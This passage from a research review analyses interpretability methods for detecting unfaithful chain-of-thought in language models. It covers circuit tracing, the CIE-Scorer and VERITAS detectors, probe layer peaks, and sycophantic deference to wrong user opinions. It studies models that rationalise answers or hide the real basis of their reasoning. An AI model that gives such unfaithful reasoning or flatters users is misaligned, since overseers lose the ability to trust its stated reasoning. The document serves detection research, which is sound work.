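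These are single prompts on one model, and Lindsey and colleagues call the examples somewhat artificial. The researchers had a clear idea of what they would find, and they report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. The cases therefore show that backward reasoning can occur, but not how common it is or whether other examples use similar circuits.

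### Comparing circuits with the text

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) automated part of this work by building an attribution graph for each reasoning step and training a classifier on the graphs to detect errors. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to detect unfaithfulness. Its detector, CIE-Scorer, uses Zhao and colleagues' transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B but traces only a few tokens per sentence, which roughly halves memory use.

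To choose those tokens, CIE-Scorer first discards the ones the model was most likely to write. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. It traces the sentence's circuit back from the last selected token, using only features at the selected positions as sources. A graph neural network then compresses each sentence's circuit into a vector.

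CIE-Scorer also represents the text of each sentence by averaging Llama's activations at layer 15. It builds one structure from the circuit vectors and another from the text vectors, linking sentences in each by order and similarity, and then computes the distance between the two. It treats a large distance as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Features from any layer can enter the circuits, but the text vectors come only from layer 15, and the published ablations don't vary that layer.

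Both representations therefore come from inside the model. The researchers also use human labels to train the networks that produce the distance, so that it is small for faithful responses and large for unfaithful ones. The distance is thus a learned score, like a probe's output, rather than a direct measurement of the gap between the text and the computation.

They tested CIE-Scorer on FaithCoT-Bench. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful responses that the detector flags:

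| Data | Accuracy | F1 | Best F1 of any baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 69.0% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% | 79.7% | 76.2% |

In the same paper's ablation table, the AQuA and HLE-Bio results are swapped. On the first three sets, the best baseline is a language model that judges only the text, and tracing circuits improves on its F1 by at most about four points. Such differences could be due to chance, because FaithCoT-Bench has at most 100 of Llama's own responses per domain, and some must be used for training. Even if all 100 were used for testing, an accuracy of 69% would have a standard error of 4.6 points.

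CIE-Scorer may also partly detect mistakes, because its scores combine right and wrong answers, and wrong answers are more often unfaithful. Zhao and colleagues also built their graphs to find errors. Transfer between domains was uneven. Detectors trained or tested on AQuA mostly kept less than half the F1 of a detector trained on the target domain.

Shen and colleagues also compared two kinds of unfaithfulness. Post-hoc reasoning correlated more strongly with differences in the content of the sentence vectors (0.58) than with differences in the links between sentences (0.22). For chains whose steps don't properly connect, the pattern was reversed (0.24 and 0.61). They suggest that a rationalisation can be well organised even though its content has little support in the circuits. These correlations may help to distinguish the two kinds, but they don't show which layers are involved.

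### Following the reasoning by layer and phase

Wang and colleagues don't trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Their detector, VERITAS, relies on the Jacobian lens, which estimates the average effect of an activation at layer $\ell$ on the final-layer activations at the same token and all later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

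Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word probabilities shows which words the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Wang and colleagues estimated the lens from 1,000 passages of general text, so it shows an activation's typical influence and may miss an unusual path on a particular prompt.

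VERITAS divides each chain of thought into five phases of equal length. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful response, it calculates the average difference in activations between the two at every layer and phase, then finds the words, called anchors, whose lens directions best match this difference. For a new response, it records how strongly each layer and phase aligns with the anchors, which anchors appear, and whether the alignment keeps changing in the same direction. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these measurements.

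On FaithCoT-Bench, anchors for faithful reasoning often concerned the question and its context, and words about checking became more common in later phases and deeper layers. Anchors for unfaithful reasoning shifted early to words about explaining and reporting. On AQuA, alignment in the later layers of Qwen3-4B did not differ between faithful and unfaithful responses during the first 30% of the text. It then levelled off in faithful responses but kept falling in unfaithful ones, with a sharp drop in the last phase.

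The clearest difference in depth comes from BonaFide, a set of 1,016 responses that all follow a misleading hint. A response counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, alignment with the faithful anchors peaked around layers 22 and 23 for faithful responses and near layer 17 for unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues' hint-induced probes also did best at layer 17 in Llama, but probe performance and alignment with faithful anchors are different measures. Because the faithful label depends on what the text mentions, anchors such as "provided" and "statement" may simply reflect that faithful responses discuss the hint.

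VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best baselines. The language-model judges averaged only 0.575 and 0.502, but they were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The AUROCs give a fairer comparison with the probes, because they don't depend on where each method sets its threshold:

| Data | Qwen: VERITAS | Qwen: probe at last token | Llama: VERITAS | Llama: probe at last token |
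|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| AQuA | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.748 |
| LogiQA | 0.744 | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.804 | 0.605 | 0.795 | 0.625 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.673 | 0.549 | 0.627 | 0.622 |

In Llama, VERITAS was ahead by 0.03 or less on every set except TruthfulQA. Another probe on Qwen had a higher AUROC than VERITAS on BonaFide (0.898), although its balanced accuracy was much lower (0.758, against 0.852). One likely reason is that 87.5% of BonaFide's responses are unfaithful, and Wang and colleagues gave both classes equal weight when training VERITAS but not the probes. The probes used only one fixed layer (layer 10 in Qwen), so following all the layers may not be better than using the best one.

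Qwen and Llama didn't write most of these responses, so the layer results mainly describe how a model processes someone else's finished reasoning, which may differ from how a model produces its own.

### Whether the path has a particular depth

These methods point to different depths, and the graphs suggest there may be no single depth to find. Lindsey and colleagues observe that most paths begin with features for the input words, pass through more abstract features, and end with features that promote particular output words. The final token position often has nodes at every layer, while earlier positions usually have them only at lower layers, because attention tends to fetch information early. Edges can also skip layers. In the cosine example, the suggested 4, the division by 5 and the preparation to write "8" could lie at different depths, so a probe for one might peak at a layer far from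 where a probe for another peaks, even though both belong to the same rationalisation.

The layer of a node is also only approximate. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of seven Copenhagen features. With the cross-layer transcoder, all seven collapsed into features at layer 1. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it would show a computation that runs through many layers as happening at the bottom of the network. The replacement model also responds to perturbations differently from the original model, and the discrepancies grow considerably over successive layers.

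Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that exact layers matter little for detection. When they merged all of Qwen's layers into three broad stages, average balanced accuracy on FaithCoT-Bench fell only from 0.695 to 0.673. When they trained a classifier on Llama and applied it to Qwen, the features that transferred worst were those that record where the alignment appears, which kept 79% to 87% of their original performance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the evidence appearing in different layers in the two models.

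## Why the best layer might depend on the origin of the rationalisation

In Llama-3.1-8B, Angdembay and colleagues' probes worked best at layer 9 for instructed rationalisations, layer 17 for hint-induced ones and layer 29 for annotated errors. If these differences are real, early layers might encode wording left by the instruction, middle layers a conflict between the model's own answer and a suggested one, and late layers how confident or correct the answer is. The order might also be an accident of small samples and mismatched datasets. These explanations lead to different predictions, and existing results already count against some of them.

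### Wording left by an instruction

The researchers removed the instruction before they recorded activations, so a probe could detect it only through its effect on the text. For example, a request for "clear, convincing" reasoning may make a model sound more certain. Individual words are easiest to decode from early layers, so a probe that relied on such wording would tend to perform best there.

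If wording explains the peak at layer 9, a classifier that sees only the text should also do well. Classifiers using surface features barely beat chance in five of the seven models. But the peak comes from Llama, where they scored 0.64, so the other models' results can't rule out wording as the explanation there.

Llama's hint-induced traces are a better test of whether wording explains the differences in best layer. Surface features scored 0.626 on them, almost the same as on the instructed traces, yet the best layer was 17. RoBERTa, the text model, scored higher on the hint-induced traces (0.611) than on the instructed ones (0.502), so if wording were the explanation, the hint-induced probe should have peaked earlier. On the annotated wrong answers, a similar text classifier scored below 0.5. Differences in wording could therefore help explain why the annotated peak comes last, but not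 why the instructed peak comes before the hint-induced one.

The probe may have used a more specific shortcut, based on how the traces end. Only the prompt for faithful solutions included an instruction to end with a line of the form "Answer: X". The probe reads the token right after the model's last line, where an early layer could easily pick up a difference in format. If the endings had differed consistently, the AUROC would probably have been close to 1 instead of 0.757, so this shortcut can explain at most part of the signal. Deleting the last line from every trace and repeating the analysis would show how much of the signal depends on it.

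The other hint-induced sets could also test the wording explanation. Llama's surface baseline was 0.704 when the hint was a note about the answer key, and 0.547 on the LogiQA questions. If obvious wording moves the peak to earlier layers, the answer-key set should peak at the earliest layer and the LogiQA set at the latest, even though all these traces have the same origin.

### A conflict between two answers

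If the second explanation is right, the middle layers should contain both the model's own answer and the suggested one. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how a suggestion takes effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They used science questions from MMLU that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion. The model answered without a chain of thought.

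They copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and measured how much this restored the original answer. As a control, they copied the same activations into a run with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped. The model's answer letter also changes in the control, but only because the correct answer has a new letter.

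In the control, patching had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on. With the opinion present, patching began to have an effect around layer 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval. A small set of attention heads before layer 17 carries the opinion. Switching those heads off removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on the plain questions.

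These heads carried the suggested answer but did not strongly encode the correct one. The later heads that retrieve the answer encoded the correct option when the opinion was absent and the suggested option when it was present. The suggestion seems to redirect the search for an answer more than it competes with the correct answer, although the correct answer could still be present in parts of the network that the researchers didn't probe.

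*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in the same model, using the logit lens to score each answer option at every layer. When the prompt contained no opinion, the model developed a preference for the correct option in the later layers. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, the preferences diverged at layers 16 to 19 in favour of the user's option, and the model never strongly preferred the correct one.

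Their patching experiment provides little evidence about depth. They patched layer 32, the last layer, explaining that the two runs' output distributions differ most there, but elsewhere they report that the difference peaks around layer 23. The last layer's output directly determines the next word, so replacing it will change the answer regardless of where in the network the preference arose.

False examples produce something closer to a conflict. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave older models a series of classification examples with wrong labels, then used the logit lens to read the label predicted at each layer for a new item. Up to a "critical layer", accuracy was about the same as with correct examples. After it, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. Accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J and at layers 13 to 17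 in Llama-2-7B.

In GPT-J, removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with false examples from 37% to 48%. Removing only the attention heads in those layers worked just as well, while removing only the MLPs had almost no effect. In the other two models compared, the gain was only one to three percentage points. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studied addition with examples that were all off by one, also found that models split such a task into two steps, the second using the result of the first.

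So a model may form the right answer and then override it when it follows false examples, but not when it follows an opinion. The mechanism varies even among opinions. When the user only asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted a new one.

It is probably a coincidence that answer retrieval starts at layer 17 and the best hint-induced probe is also at layer 17. Angdembay and colleagues removed the hint before they recorded activations, so no opinion remained for the early heads to carry, and the model had already written its answer. Their questions were also mathematical, while Chen and colleagues excluded mathematics because it probably uses different mechanisms.

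The answer in the text could still conflict with the one the model would have reached itself. The probes scored higher on problems that Llama had failed three times, which fits this version of the explanation, although the greater difficulty of those problems could also explain the scores. If this version is correct, scores should also peak in the middle layers for instructed traces in which the model justified an answer it would not have found unaided.

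### Confidence and correctness in late layers

Correctness can't be the signal that any of the three probes detected, because it is constant within each comparison. The annotated comparison includes only wrong answers, and the other two include only right ones. If correctness varied within a comparison and late layers represented it, unfaithful responses should be easiest to detect in those layers, because they are more often wrong.

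The late peak in the annotated set might be due to wrong answers rather than to naturally occurring rationalisation. This is the only set made up of wrong answers, and a model might represent unfaithfulness at a different depth when its answer is wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B would be the better model for checking this, because its probe for annotated right answers gave a significant result and Llama's did not.

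Confidence is harder to rule out, since a model can be more or less sure of a wrong answer. Two of the automatic metrics bear on it indirectly. One, prefix instability, measures how much the model's answer probabilities change from one step of the reasoning to the next:

$$\mathrm{PI} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert p_t - p_{t-1}\rVert_1$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution over answers after step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The other metric is the step-removal score. A model that had low confidence, or that kept changing its answer, should usually score high on at least one of them. On wrong answers, neither metric separated honest errors from unfaithful ones (AUROC 0.481 and 0.530). This is evidence against a simple version of the confidence explanation, but neither metric measures the model's final confidence. Adding the probability of the final answer as a baseline would test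 that directly.

A signal in late layers may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the probe detects whether the response ends in a readable answer. In the released FaithCoT-Bench data, across all four models, 80 of the 281 honest errors (28%) have no readable final answer, compared with 25 of the 233 unfaithful ones (11%). A probe that detected only this difference would have an AUROC of about 0.59 on these responses. The imbalance may be larger or smaller among Llama's 144 wrong answers, so the analysis needs repeating without the responses that lack a readable final answer.

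### Chance, datasets and difficulty

Three layers drawn at random from 32 would on average fall at about layers 8, 17 and 25. The observed peaks at 9, 17 and 29 are close to that, so their wide spacing is not evidence of anything by itself. Their order isn't surprising either, because random peaks would be equally likely to fall in any of the six possible orders, and one could find a plausible explanation for most of them afterwards.

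The sets also differ in ways unrelated to the origin of the rationalisation. Only the instructed and hint-induced sets consist entirely of maths problems. The hint-induced probe may also peak at the layer where difficulty is easiest to detect. Plotting the question-only probe by layer would help test this. If it also peaked at layer 17, difficulty would be the likely explanation.

Results from more models would help show whether an early peak is due to chance. Angdembay and colleagues have instructed traces from seven models. If the peak were equally likely to fall at any depth, the chance of it falling in the first third of all seven networks would be about 1 in 2,000. A consistent early peak would therefore be strong evidence against chance, even if the peak in each model were uncertain.

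There is reason to expect models to differ. With the same hints and questions, the best layers for recovering the hinted option in Mirtaheri and Belkin's three models ranged from just over halfway up the network to the very top. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B represents sycophancy on questions of fact and sycophancy on matters of opinion more separately than Gemma-3-12B does. Llama might therefore distinguish between kinds of rationalisation that another model treats alike.

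### Layer 17 and layer 28 in the same model

Both hint studies used Llama-3.1-8B, but one has its best layer at 17 and the other at 28. The two probes had quite different tasks:

| | Best at layer 17 | Best at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Angdembay and colleagues | Mirtaheri and Belkin |
| The probe predicts | Whether the trace is hint-induced or unaided | Which option the hint named |
| Readout position | End of the turn, after the answer | End of the reasoning, before the answer |
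| Hint in the context | No | Yes |
| Activations | Re-encoded | Recorded during generation |
| Probe | Linear, on 50 components | Non-linear |
| Layers tried | All | At most 16 |

These results are compatible because a model can encode the hinted option most clearly at one depth and whether a hint changed its answer most clearly at another. Mirtaheri and Belkin also read the activations just before the model answers, when late layers are preparing to output an option. They tested only about every third or fourth layer in that part of the network, so the true best layer could be anywhere from about 25 to 28.

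The real disagreement is with their other probe, which predicted whether the hint had changed the answer. Its task is much closer to the one where performance peaked at layer 17, but this probe's AUROC rose with depth. The type of probe is unlikely to explain the difference, because linear probes did better than non-linear ones at Llama's last layer.

The choice of classes is a more likely reason. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe could succeed largely by separating wrong options from right ones, so its AUROC would rise with depth if late layers represent correctness. Angdembay and colleagues' probe could not use that distinction.

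The hint's presence in the context could also explain why AUROC rose with depth. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could feed Mirtaheri and Belkin's recorded traces back through Llama without the hint and retrain the probes. If AUROC still rose with depth, the hint's presence would not be the cause.

### Readable early, effective late

Even a reliable peak might lie far from the layers where the information affects the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) reports a large gap between the two in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The model played both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, with characters ranging from a school student to a professor. The characters never stated their credentials, so each had to infer expertise from the other's writing.

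Probes identified the partner's expertise most accurately at layer 8 (0.79, against 0.25 for guessing), and by layer 40 they did little better than guessing. The researchers then patched activations between conversations in which the partner had different levels of expertise, and measured the effect with a probe on the last layer they sampled. On a scale where 1 means the patch transferred the whole difference, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. They conclude that the model represents expertise well before it acts on it.

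The patch is less specific than this conclusion requires. The researchers took the difference between the two activations and added it to the target:

$$h_{\text{target}} + \left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}\right) = h_{\text{source}}$$

Patching replaces the whole vector, including everything else that differs between the two conversations, so the effect must approach 1 as the patch gets closer to the layer the probe reads. After a patch at layer 8, many attention layers can still overwrite the vector with information from the unpatched conversation. The last-layer probe is also a doubtful measure of expertise, because probes could barely read the partner's expertise in the upper half of the network.

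The random vectors that Okamoto and Sarti used as a control can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the rest of the conversation. Patching between two different conversations with equally expert partners would separate them. Chen and colleagues' swapped letters provide this kind of control in the sycophancy experiment. The evidence there for an early effect of the opinion is the difference between the two curves, not the rise in either one.

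The weaker conclusion still holds, because a probe can work best at a layer where changing the activation does almost nothing. This could be true of layer 9 for instructed rationalisation. Wang, Li and colleagues may have made the reverse mistake. Because activations for beginners and experts overlapped at layer 32, they inferred that models don't represent a user's claimed expertise. If the signal for claimed expertise fades with depth, as it did here for inferred expertise, they would have missed it by looking only at the top layer.

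Okamoto and Sarti also propose that the gap between the best layer for a probe and the first layer with an effect grows with how much the model has to infer. Their hypothesis predicts the largest gap for naturally occurring rationalisation, which has no stated cause, whereas an instruction states the answer outright. The hypothesis doesn't predict the order of the peaks. In their data, the inferred trait was readable a tenth of the way up the network, while the annotated set, which has the least explicit cause, had the latest peak.

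### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

A decisive experiment would need the same problems under all three origins. One way to do this is to choose multiple-choice problems on which the model sometimes gives option X unaided, and to collect responses ending in X from three prompts:

1. the question alone;
2. the question with a hint towards X;
3. the question with a request to explain why X might be right and then give a final answer.

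The researchers would then apply the same test of faithfulness to every response. They could replace its reasoning with an equally plausible argument for another option and see whether the model still answers X. If it does, the original reasoning probably didn't determine the answer. The test is imperfect because models sometimes detect edits, so people should also judge a sample of the responses. But using one test would give the label the same meaning for each origin, and probes would compare responses that all end in X and come from the same type of prompt.

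For every response, the researchers would record activations as the model writes, at the last prompt token and at the end of the reasoning. They would then run the model on the same text again without the hint or instruction. If the best layer changes between the two versions, it depends on the prompt as well as the text.

To put an interval on each peak, they would resample the problems, keep all the responses to one problem together, retrain every probe and note the best layer. The quantity of interest is the difference between two origins in the same resample $b$, such as

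$$D^{(b)} = \hat{\ell}^{(b)}_{\text{hint}} - \hat{\ell}^{(b)}_{\text{instructed}}$$

If the middle 95% of these differences includes zero, the data don't establish an order. The researchers should also report the first layer where the AUROC is at least halfway from 0.5 to its peak, because the location of the peak is unstable when the curve is flat. Halawi and colleagues used a similar rule to locate their critical layers.

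Such a study would have to be large. With 1,000 responses in each class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.013. If the errors at two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.008, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.02. With 250 responses per class, the standard error of the difference is about 0.016, which is too large. FaithCoT-Bench has only 221 unfaithful responses from Llama and Qwen together.

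Each explanation then predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Wording | The early peak disappears when another model paraphrases all the responses |
| Conflict | The middle peak is stronger for problems where the model rarely gives X unaided |
| Confidence | The late peak disappears among responses with equal final-answer probabilities |
| Chance or dataset | The intervals include zero, or the order changes with new problems |

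The last step is to patch at all three peaks for all three origins. The patch has to come before the answer, because changing the end-of-turn token can't affect text that the model has already written. It should change only the component along the direction that separates the two classes. Patches in later layers tend to have larger effects whatever they contain, so effects should be compared between origins at the same layer. If layer 17 matters specifically for hints, a patch there should change hinted answers more than instructed or unprompted ones, and patches at layers 9 and 29 should not show this difference.
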